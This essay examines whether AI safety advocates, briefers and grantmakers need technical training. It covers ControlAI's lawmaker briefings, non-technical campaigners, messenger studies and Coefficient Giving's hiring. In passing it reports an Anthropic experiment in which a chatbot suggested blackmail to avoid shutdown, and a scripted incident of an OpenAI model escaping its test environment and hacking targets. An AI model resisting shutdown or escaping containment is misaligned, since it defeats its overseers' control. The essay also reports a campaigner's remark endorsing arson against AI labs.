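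Legislators hear about AI from many sources besides ControlAI. In June 2026, Lord McNally, a member of the Lords committee on communications and digital matters, said that briefings on AI seemed to come from the technology sector on one side and, on the other, mainly from the creative industries and figures such as the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Pope (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Burnham moved closer to ControlAI's concerns on 30 November, when he said that humans must always keep control of AI and promised to put it at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. He proposed four guardrails, which include independent checks on developers but no ban. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes his warning to conversations with the government's technical body, the AI Security Institute, and with the leaders of AI companies, though signatures in Parliament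 may have made the subject safer for him to raise.

### How to test whether technical training helps

García Martínez is technically literate. She can explain how neural networks learn, she follows new research, and after 140 briefings she has probably heard most of the questions a lawmaker will ask. Her record shows that a person can do this work without research skill or a technical degree. She compares the work to tennis, which nobody learns by reading. An acquaintance who was about to launch his own campaign told her that studying political science hadn't prepared him for it.

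Technical training doesn't seem to make people worse at briefing lawmakers. García Martínez has heard researchers say that their background makes them unsuited to it, but she says some of her colleagues with science degrees and research experience do it very well. However, she gives no separate figures for them, and nobody has compared briefers by background.

ControlAI's existing records couldn't show whether technical literacy makes someone better at briefing lawmakers. With only about three advisers in the UK, a difference between technical and non-technical briefers might just be a difference between two people. Most meetings had two briefers, so it would be hard to attribute the result to either one. An adviser who did more briefings in 2026 would also have had an easier job than one who started in 2024.

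A proper comparison would need several briefers of each kind, working alone or in matched pairs, with the same materials and over the same months. Lawmakers would have to be assigned to them at random. The number of lawmakers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the shares who sign after meeting each kind of briefer. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one kind persuaded 60% and the other 40%, the study would need about 95 lawmakers in each group, already more than ControlAI's 160 British meetings could supply. For 55% against 45%, it would need about 390 in each, and more still if lawmakers influenced one another.

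Signatures alone would also be the wrong measure, because a charming briefer who gets the facts wrong could still collect many. A better study would ask lawmakers or their staff a few weeks later to explain why AI systems sometimes deceive people, and have researchers mark the answers without knowing who gave the briefing. Recording the meetings would be difficult, since García Martínez once made a parliamentarian uneasy just by taking notes. An easier first step, borrowed from Collins's imitation game, would be to give briefers of both kinds the same twenty questions that lawmakers have asked and have AI researchers grade their written replies.

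## Public campaigns led by people without technical training

John Sherman spent decades making television and video in Baltimore. He told Transformer that he "didn't know anything about AI" until a couple of years ago. Then he read a 2023 article in *TIME* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that everyone on Earth would die soon after somebody built a powerful enough AI. In late 2023, Sherman started *For Humanity*, a podcast about extinction risk. He tries to reach voters, while ControlAI's advisers brief lawmakers one at a time. He is now president of the AI Risk Network, which produces several such shows, and runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now.

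Sherman jokes that editing in Adobe Premiere is "about as technical as I get", and his network doesn't expect more technical skill from its presenters. *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, its advertisement for a parent to help present a show about AI and families, says applicants don't need to be experts and offers to help them find guests.

### Video makers and protesters

Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen founded the Frame Fellowship to train more people who can hold an audience's attention. Singh (2026) reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, worked in San Francisco from January to March 2026. They made over 260 videos and other pieces, which drew an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most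 of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and 60% of what they published during the eight-week fellowship had to be about AI's effects on society.

The 14 fellows in the second cohort, which ran from September to November, had more mixed backgrounds. *Meet the Fellows* lists an advertising director and a former CNBC correspondent, but about five fellows had worked or trained in AI, data science or software. The correspondent was to work with Andon Labs to turn its AI experiments into stories, so she would have had researchers available to check her scripts.

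Such checks matter because a video can mislead people without containing a false statement. Drew Spartz, a YouTuber who mentored the first cohort, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it until a detail deep in Anthropic's paper led him to replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video then reached 10 million views. Someone who saw only the title could easily think that a chatbot had tried to kill a real person. Deciding whether the new title was fair takes editorial judgement, but it also requires understanding the paper.

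Michaël Trazzi, a fellow in the first cohort, organised the Stop the AI Race protest on 21 March 2026. Protesters marched from Anthropic's San Francisco office to those of OpenAI and xAI, and asked the head of each company to promise to pause frontier AI development if every other lab did the same. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" of protesters, while Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported nearly 200. Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having gone, and Singh gives more than 200. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, according to Futurism, but even 200 people would put little pressure on most politicians.

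The march is also a poor example of non-technical campaigning. Academics, former employees of AI companies and Nate Soares took part. Transformer described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white, and one sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke that relies on knowing that GPUs are the chips used to train AI models. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, had already offered a reason why such protests stay small. She said in a podcast interview, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

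### The case for ordinary messengers

Supporters of a popular movement point out that politicians respond to what they think their constituents want. The AI industry has far more money than its critics, and one network of pro-AI political committees claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's power by persuasion alone and need allies who can bring voters with them.

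They also think the central worry is easy to explain. Sherman says that companies are building systems they can't control and don't understand, and that experts say these systems could kill everybody. Getting the claim about companies right takes only basic technical literacy, but the claim about experts should say "some experts", since The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger.

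ControlAI got far more views by paying other YouTube creators than from its own channel. All the videos on its channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. SciShow's star, Hank Green, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so a sponsor can reach a creator's audience without persuading the creator.

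Researchers can learn to speak plainly. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, told the Frame fellows that he had practised on strangers in bars and Ubers. He said they had never heard of "mesa-optimizers" but wanted to know why he thought everyone might die. He would find it much harder to gain the audience of Janet Oganah, a fellow who grew up partly in Kenya and posts on TikTok about AI and jobs. About 70% of her viewers are women, and many live in East Africa or belong to the African diaspora. Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities.

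He is willing to begin with other subjects, such as children or data centres, and calls them "side roads" to extinction risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which message in each set was most likely to make them act and which was least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The study measured what people said would move them, but did not test whether they acted. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that campaign on AI, including the Seismic Foundation.

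### Leicht's objection and McCoy's reply

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that deliberately building a movement would put two of the field's strengths at risk: the credibility of its experts and genuine public support for regulating AI.

In a 2025 vote, 99 US senators rejected a plan to stop states from passing AI laws. Leicht argues that they did so because they believed the public's opposition was spontaneous. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising that opposition, supporters of the plan could have dismissed it as paid for. He also argues that such campaigns would harm experts' reputations, because most people know little about the field and would judge a careful research group by the wildest protester. Radical activists sometimes help moderate ones, but Leicht says this depends on the public being able to tell them apart, which is difficult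 when the same donors fund both.

He also thinks that a mass movement would struggle to keep up with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of 10^25 operations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. A small group of informed people can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but supporters who joined a movement because of that proposal may feel betrayed if the movement drops it. This worry is realistic, since SB 1047's compute threshold became a worse guide to danger within two years.

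AI campaigners also lack a measure like road deaths, which road safety campaigners can use to judge whether a new law has worked. If companies stopped releasing their best models and used them only internally, the movement might celebrate a change that made things worse. Leicht expects a movement in this position to drift towards causes that attract more people, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that people with a "really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding" would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups, citing arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

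Leicht would rather see narrow groups, each speaking for a real constituency on an issue it already cares about. His model is Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047. He added in a reply to a reader that democratic engagement is "clearly important" and that he opposes only strategically incubating a movement.

McCoy calls Leicht's position "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" common in AI safety. He says Congress will eventually legislate on AI and the organised groups that turn up will shape the result, so if AI safety advocates stay away, the law will leave out their concerns. McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees these issues as symptoms of a few investors and executives gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them, a problem that also worries people who fear extinction.

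This is a good answer to anyone who wants to avoid politics altogether, but Leicht does not want to avoid it. It also leaves open whether measures against extinction would survive in a coalition whose members joined for other reasons. Some evidence suggests certain measures could. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups in July supported six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction could both support testing. Someone who joined because of a data centre next to the school would be harder to persuade to support a ban on superintelligence. Agreeing with a policy in a focus group is also much easier than campaigning for it.

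### Sherman's two weeks at the Center for AI Safety

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and national spokesperson. CAIS is the San Francisco nonprofit that published the extinction statement ControlAI hands to lawmakers. It wanted him to create podcasts, video advertisements and local campaigns to get ordinary families talking about AI risk. CAIS's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* mentions his Peabody Award and the 150,000 YouTube subscribers his podcast had gained in 18 months. It also quotes him as saying that extinction means "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", so CAIS knew he used such language when it announced his hiring.

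A little over two weeks later, CAIS parted ways with Sherman after clips surfaced from a podcast in which he called burning down the country's AI labs the "proper reaction" to the race between them. CAIS said this kind of language was contrary to its values. Sherman said he regretted his language and had meant that people who discover the risk to their lives will reasonably want to shut AI development down.

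On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called dirk complained that CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign, and argued that Sherman had only predicted what the public would do if it understood the danger. Another user replied that public speakers address everyone who is listening, including people who are already unstable. The two then argued over the American legal definition of incitement, which, as dirk pointed out, requires a call for violence in the near future. A third user thought people needed to say such things, but perhaps not at an organisation trying to build alliances and pass laws.

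Dirk's reading is generous, because calling a reaction "proper" endorses it. But nobody in this exchange accused Sherman of misunderstanding AI, and a machine-learning professor could have said the same thing. Sherman showed poor judgement in public speech, the subject he knew best. After decades in television, he should have known how the sentence would sound in a short clip. CAIS also made a mistake, because it could have listened to more of his podcast before making him its spokesperson.

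Technical knowledge might have helped indirectly. Arson can seem justified only to someone almost certain that the labs will kill everyone, and knowing how much researchers disagree may make it harder to be that certain. However, Yudkowsky can explain how a transformer works and is at least as sure of the danger as Sherman.

The worry about unstable listeners is serious. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a Molotov cocktail thrown at the house of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. He had written online about extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Transformer doesn't connect him with Sherman. It argues that organised campaigns give angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect.

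The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later made Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, its head of public engagement. CAIS's president, Devin Kim, praised her career of "making complex, high-stakes stories legible". CAIS had again chosen a communications professional, which suggests it didn't blame Sherman's lack of technical training.

### Do experts persuade the public better?

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources Americans said they trusted for guidance on AI safety included researchers at universities and nonprofits, though one in five people trusted nobody. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) also reports that people trust independent scientists and distrust chief executives. But people who say they trust scientists may be just as easily persuaded by someone else. To test this, researchers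 would have to give randomly chosen groups the same message and change only the messenger. There seems to be no good experiment of this kind on extinction from AI.

The closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), is about AI and the environment. It randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups each read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet on either the benefits or the harms of AI for the environment. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows the difference between the average rating of each group that read a text and that of the group that read nothing.

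| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Harms of AI | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text mattered far more than the messenger. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger made a significant difference to only one, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. That result could easily be due to chance.

The results for policy are less certain. On a similar scale, the texts about harms raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on average. The scientist's version raised it by 7.6, which implies roughly 3 for the news version. But among the texts about benefits, the news version had the larger effect, lowering support more than the scientist's version did. If the groups were about the same size, the reported p-values imply that any difference between messengers has a margin of error of around six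 points. The experiment could therefore have missed an advantage for scientists as large as the average effect of the texts about harms.

It also didn't test anyone like Sherman. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists' authority. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) changed the stated author of messages on four other policies, including drug imports and geoengineering. People who were told that an AI had written a message were no harder to persuade, but this study didn't compare a researcher with a worried parent either.

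In July, participants in the Engagious focus groups heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe, which was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Because all three sell AI, this is a poor test of how people respond to independent experts. The August script instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious says this had a "sizable persuasive effect", but doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

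Storytelling has better evidence behind it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Every story raised concern, but those about one identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those that used statistics. A television producer is probably better at writing such stories than most researchers.

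The people running these experiments choose each messenger's audience, but outside a laboratory viewers choose whom to watch. Even if a researcher and Oganah were equally persuasive with the same script, most of her viewers might never see the researcher's video. A study of the Frame fellows would have to find out how many of their viewers had never heard the argument before, ask them some weeks later what they remembered, and check whether it was true.

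## Coefficient Giving's search for grantmakers

Most nonprofits in AI safety depend on grants, and probably well over half of the field's philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its largest backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Alexander Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors.

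Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending has grown quickly. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, perhaps because it counts more kinds of grants. In 2017, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety.

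Very few people decide where this money goes. Julian Hazell was a grantmaker at Coefficient for two and a half years and then moved to a smaller funder, the Astralis Foundation. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), he estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do the job, though he spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. If they directed $1 billion a year between them, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

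More money may be coming. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37–100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies have gone public. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has now done so.

Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the person who wrote the 80,000 Hours career profile. Most of the others who describe the job either do it or recruit for it, so they have reasons to stress its importance.

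### How a grant investigation works

Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, an advertisement for a 2026 hiring round (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks), describes a grant investigation as a practical research project to decide whether to fund something and how much to give. The work often begins before anyone applies. Grantmakers meet people at conferences, publish calls for proposals and read new research to find people with good ideas. Sometimes they decide that a new organisation is needed and look for someone to found it.

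Jake Mendel, who did theoretical research before joining Coefficient's technical AI safety team, gives an example in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of compute for an experiment, and Mendel encouraged him to think bigger. After more conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something ambitious in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. They founded Theorem, which Mendel describes as the first startup in this field that Y Combinator accepted. It later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A grantmaker with only basic technical literacy could have approved the $10,000, but would have had trouble seeing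 what else the request might lead to.

Hazell's work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, required knowledge of the AI safety field but hardly any understanding of how models work. He had noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety, and he thought IAPS could run one that taught practical policy skills. IAPS had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant led it to go ahead.

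When assessing a project, the grantmaker asks whether the idea makes sense, how similar projects have fared and what is likely to go wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers seldom calculate cost-effectiveness. They rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and the results of past grants, and keep calculations for smaller questions such as conference attendance. If a team proposes a way to detect deception inside a model, the grantmaker has to work out whether the experiment could show what the team hopes. For a policy project, the hard question may instead be about a court or a committee. Hazell has had to learn quickly about American tort law and hiring problems in the EU, which have little to do with the technology, as well as what stops AI companies from monitoring their models in use.

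Grantmakers also have to judge people. Applicants present themselves favourably, so grantmakers talk to former colleagues and neutral experts as well. The 80,000 Hours profile describes a case, blended from several real ones, in which an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff. The applicant has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with their new team. Technical literacy doesn't help a funder decide whether to still count the old behaviour against them. It does help in judging whether a researcher is good, just as knowing Washington helps in judging a think tank's founder. The profile's writer has often heard grantmakers doubt that somebody "would come across well on Capitol Hill".

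Grantmakers usually know less about a subject than the experts they can call, and those experts don't always agree. In *More on Deferral* (2026), Alex Lawsen, who recruits technical people for Coefficient's AI governance team, recalls questions on which tens of millions of dollars depended. Two of the world's top five or so specialists gave him contradictory answers. He thinks a grantmaker has to follow each expert's explanation of how the thing works, object where it seems weak and judge the reply, much as Collins did with Barish over the gravitational-wave detector, rather than just pick the expert they like best. Experts may also answer a related question without noticing. For example, one who is asked whether a safety method will work on next year's models might explain how well it works on this year's.

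The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for whoever approves the grant, explaining how strong the evidence is and which facts would change the decision. Some grantmakers write directly for donors, who usually know less about the field than a colleague would. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The organisation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Requiring fewer approvals speeds up decisions, which helps applicants with other job offers, but it also leaves fewer people to catch an investigator's technical mistake.

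After making a grant, a grantmaker might talk to the grantee as rarely as once a year or as often as every other week. Some help find board members or a coach for a first-time chief executive. Grantmakers also decide whether to renew grants, and several told 80,000 Hours about grantees who were shocked to lose their funding because they hadn't understood earlier warnings. To renew a research group's grant, somebody has to judge whether its results are good. A fellowship is easier for an outsider to assess, because its funder can count how many fellows found jobs in the field, though not how many would have found them anyway.

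### Specialists and generalists

Coefficient doesn't expect one person to know all of this. On large grants with a technical side, Mendel often works with a generalist. He thinks about the research while the generalist checks matters such as whether the organisation has a healthy board.

Coefficient Giving's requirements vary accordingly. The table draws on the 2026 advertisement, Mendel's post, *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*, and Coefficient Giving's job notice for a chief of staff for its technical team.

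| Role | Technical knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Generalist grantmaker | No technical expertise, but familiarity with the field |
| AI governance grantmaker | None required, though a technical background is one of three kinds of experience the team particularly wants |
| Technical AI safety grantmaker | Enough to succeed in a research career |
| Specialist in AI companies' safety frameworks | "Technical fluency", with a PhD or similar depth as an advantage |
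| Chief of staff, technical AI safety | None |

The 2026 advertisement gives replicating a technical paper as an example of what applicants don't need to be able to do. This removes only the need for research skills, but someone who couldn't follow the paper at all would struggle with experts who contradict each other. Lawsen also says that even the governance team is particularly short of technical capacity.

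Coefficient's experience in biosecurity suggests that training in a subject isn't always necessary to make grants in it. In its 2026 advertisement, Coefficient says that many of its most effective biosecurity grantmakers came from outside biology, though expertise can be a significant advantage for work that combines AI and biology. The technical AI safety team also has mixed backgrounds. It trains new grantmakers through MATS, a fellowship programme mostly for researchers. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, one mentor used to do machine-learning research, while another was a director of operations and spent six years at the charity evaluator GiveWell. MATS says these mentors look for technical knowledge, among other things, but calls it "slightly less important" for generalists.

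### Whether technical knowledge leads to better grants

Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants, wrote when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back its technical AI safety funding for a year or two. He attributed this partly to difficulty hiring technical grantmakers. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they had been missing, they were "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. More technical staff would help with this shortage of projects only if they could create new ones.

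The technical team grew from one investigator to three in about a year. According to Mendel, its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. If Coefficient's published totals cover the same grants, funding outside the technical team grew by about two thirds, from roughly $128 million to $211 million. Technical funding grew much faster, as one would expect if a shortage of technical grantmakers had been limiting it. Mendel adds that the quality of the grants stayed about the same, but this is the team's judgement of its own work.

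A colleague commented on Mendel's post that, without him, Coefficient would have made fewer and less useful grants in two areas, the study of models' inner workings and theoretical research. According to the colleague, Mendel knew these areas better, so he wrote a better call for proposals, which drew better applications. He could also assess them faster and defend unusual ones to other staff. The colleague left the obvious benefit, Mendel's ability to choose between proposals, until last. Friendliness towards Mendel and an interest in recruiting may have biased this account, but the colleague had first-hand knowledge and was admitting to knowing less than Mendel.

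A more critical commenter thought that most of Coefficient's grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to see which projects address the hardest parts of the problem, and that adding one who had it might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. But the commenter was judging Coefficient's choices by one group of researchers' views about what the hard parts are. Researchers who disagree with that group are also technically knowledgeable, so hiring a technically literate grantmaker also means choosing between these views.

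Neither commenter compares the results of grants chosen by technical people with those of grants chosen by non-technical people. Other funders sometimes pay for projects that Coefficient has turned down, so Coefficient could check its old assessments to see whose doubts proved right. In research on controlling future systems, even that would take years, for the same reason that the field lacks track records.

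### How high the hiring bar should be

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, the head of Coefficient's AI governance team, appealed for grantmaker applicants in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he argued, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. He had extended the application deadline because of "insufficient applications".

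A month later, an unsuccessful applicant posted Coefficient's rejection email under the appeal. Coefficient wrote that it had received more than 1,500 applications. The appeal and the email can both be accurate if few applicants were suitable, but several readers felt the appeal had misled them.

Sources disagree about what makes somebody suitable. 80,000 Hours asks for at least a baseline understanding of AI safety and ideally professional experience in it, though it accepts that expertise in another relevant area can make up for a weaker background. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) quotes earlier 80,000 Hours advice that suggested a much longer route through technical research and management at an AI company. Muehlhauser, however, says that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. He names four members of his team, including Hazell, who joined that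 way and soon directed a lot of grant money. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

Hazell had written that the scarce people were relatively senior, with perhaps six years' experience, and some readers took this as a requirement for the job. He replied that grantmakers don't need to be senior, but that being young and bright isn't enough. Many bright applicants lack other qualities he looks for, such as noticing what nobody is working on, judging people well and starting projects unprompted. Senior staff are scarcer because somebody has to manage the juniors. Another reader asked why, in that case, Coefficient didn't hire more managers.

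Part of this disagreement comes from treating years of employment as a measure of knowledge. A graduate who has read and argued about AI safety since nineteen may know more about the field than an engineer with a decade in industry. The rejection email fits this reading. According to the email, successful applicants had meaningful earlier exposure to AI safety or a related field, suggested good projects to fund, and reasoned well under uncertainty in a short exercise. It didn't mention machine-learning degrees or years of employment.

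The technical team has a different problem. Mendel wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them would rather do research. When Coefficient offered him his job, he was the only candidate left.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a governance grantmaker who had started young argues for hiring young people. The grantmaker says the most important qualities, such as initiative and sharing the funder's aims, don't depend on experience, so it is usually safer to hire someone who has them and give them time to learn. Critics reply that such grantmakers have seldom done the advocacy they fund. The disagreement is more about institutional knowledge than technical literacy.

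### Scott Alexander's challenge

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the job was so hard to fill. He has been a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. These evaluators have been around the field for a while but may not have six years' experience. In a month or two they direct millions of dollars, mostly on the common-sense grounds that an organisation seems good and needs money. Alexander argued in a comment under Muehlhauser's appeal that either this method works and is easy, so Coefficient could use it too, or the job is hard and SFF is doing harm. He named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million, including METR, which tests AI models, and MATS.

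Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient can think well of an organisation and still leave it short of money, for several reasons:

- The organisation may want money from other funders, so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient.
- More money might do some good there, but less than Coefficient expects from its other grants.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess everyone every few months.
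- It may be waiting in a queue because nobody has time to investigate.

He also said he sometimes knew things about SFF's grantees that made him doubtful, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen them. He said the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and on creating organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications. As far as he knew, SFF only answered applications.

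Alexander had left out a possibility that this reply brings in. SFF's grants could be useful and fairly easy to make, but Coefficient would still have a reason not to copy SFF if it could find grants that do twice as much good per dollar. The last item on Muehlhauser's list is weaker, since he concedes there that good organisations are kept waiting because Coefficient lacks staff. A quick, common-sense decision might well be better for them than another year of waiting. But quick decisions can go wrong, and one reader mentioned Coefficient's 2017 grant to OpenAI as a reason for care.

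Coefficient Giving seems to have moved somewhat closer to Alexander's position since then. In June, Hazell wrote that investigations across the field were less rigorous than a year earlier. By September, Coefficient was reporting shorter investigations and fewer approvals.

The two kinds of grant also require different knowledge. An SFF evaluator who gives more money to a well-known group can rely on its reputation and past work, which is mostly field context. Someone who wants to create an organisation for, say, monitoring models' written reasoning has to judge what such monitoring could achieve and whether a particular founder could build it. That requires conversational literacy, or a colleague who has it.

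It is unclear whether creating organisations works well enough to justify the staff. Aaron Scher, another commenter, wrote that there is currently plenty of money but not many strong applicants, so more grantmakers help only if they can turn money into good new projects. Scher had not seen strong enough evidence to be confident that they can. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" with this so far, and Theorem is a good public example, but funders tend to publicise their successes. The largest recent bet of this kind, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, is too new to judge.

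### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch tried to settle the matter by calculation. Extrapolating from an earlier estimate, he put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 1,400. He assumed 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers for each. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker handles about three organisations, and he expected a typical grantmaker to manage many more. Some grants are simple renewals, and many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grant.

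The ratio of workers to grantmakers is uncertain. With a workforce of 1,400, Hazell's range of 30 to 60 grantmakers puts it anywhere from 23 to 47 workers each. A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb thought 1,400 was too low because it left out academics and staff at AI companies. Including them would raise the ratio, though Abramovitch had said company staff were among the people who don't need grants.

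cb's main objection was that the ratio counts the wrong people. Grantmakers spend much of their time bringing in people who don't yet work on AI safety, so one should compare their number with everybody who could be doing useful work if they had funding. Renewals can take time too, since grantmakers help with plans and hiring. Another commenter noted that many grants go to individual researchers for short periods, and each of these takes time to assess.

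Abramovitch found this unconvincing. He replied that at a ratio of one to one, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves, so the ratio must matter at some point. He added that a comparison with everyone who might join the field is of little use, because that could be nearly anyone. He also suggested that if Coefficient has more money than good projects, perhaps its talented staff should leave to start some. His ratio can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much good an extra founder or grantmaker would do.

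Coefficient made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in 2026. Investigating one $160 million grant moves as much money as investigating 160 grants of $1 million, so spending can triple without tripling the staff. In May, Muehlhauser expected to move about $1 billion that year. By September, Coefficient was on track for more than that, although it still described staff time as its main constraint. Each unfilled post therefore probably does not leave $30 million unspent. The shortage probably limits small grants and grants to new organisations more, since these take the most time per dollar and, in technical areas, the most knowledge.

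### Paying outside reviewers

One reader of the appeal asked how often these funders use part-time outside reviewers, which he called the standard way to remove such a bottleneck. He drew a comparison with space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages and take specialist knowledge to assess. He admitted that truly independent AI specialists might be harder to find.

Lightcone Commons, a funding platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, uses paid evaluators. Donors can allocate money to an evaluator's choices, and the evaluator receives 2% of it, or $100,000 on $5 million. The platform keeps another 3%. Evaluators can recommend any organisation, whether or not it has applied. They argue with one another about their recommendations, and donors can read records of those arguments before committing money.

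Such a system can reach people whom Coefficient can't hire. The person who criticised Coefficient's technical understanding also sent it a list of about ten researchers who might make good grantmakers. Many of them didn't want to give up research, but would be interested in having a budget to hand out on the side.

The payment rewards evaluators for persuading donors, however, and a persuasive evaluator isn't always a good one. Donors who know little about AI face the problem Goldman described. The records give them two of his five kinds of evidence, showing who answers objections and, eventually, whose choices turned out well. In a field this small, a reviewer is also likely to be assessing friends, rivals or a former employer.

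Outside reviewers could do the technical part of assessing a research grant, such as checking whether an experiment can show what its proposer hopes it will. Generalists can do the work that reviewers wouldn't, such as finding the founder, weighing the references and staying in touch for two years afterwards. But somebody at the funder still has to choose the reviewers and ask them the right question. For one unusual grant, a generalist could probably ask a trusted researcher for help with this. A funder that spends $140 million a year on technical research needs at least a few staff who notice when a reviewer has answered a different question from the one asked.

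## Disputed funding decisions on OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Eight years later, it refused to fund the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington advocacy group that closed soon afterwards. People in AI safety still argue about both decisions. Critics of each say the funder didn't know enough, but they seldom mean about AI.

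### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

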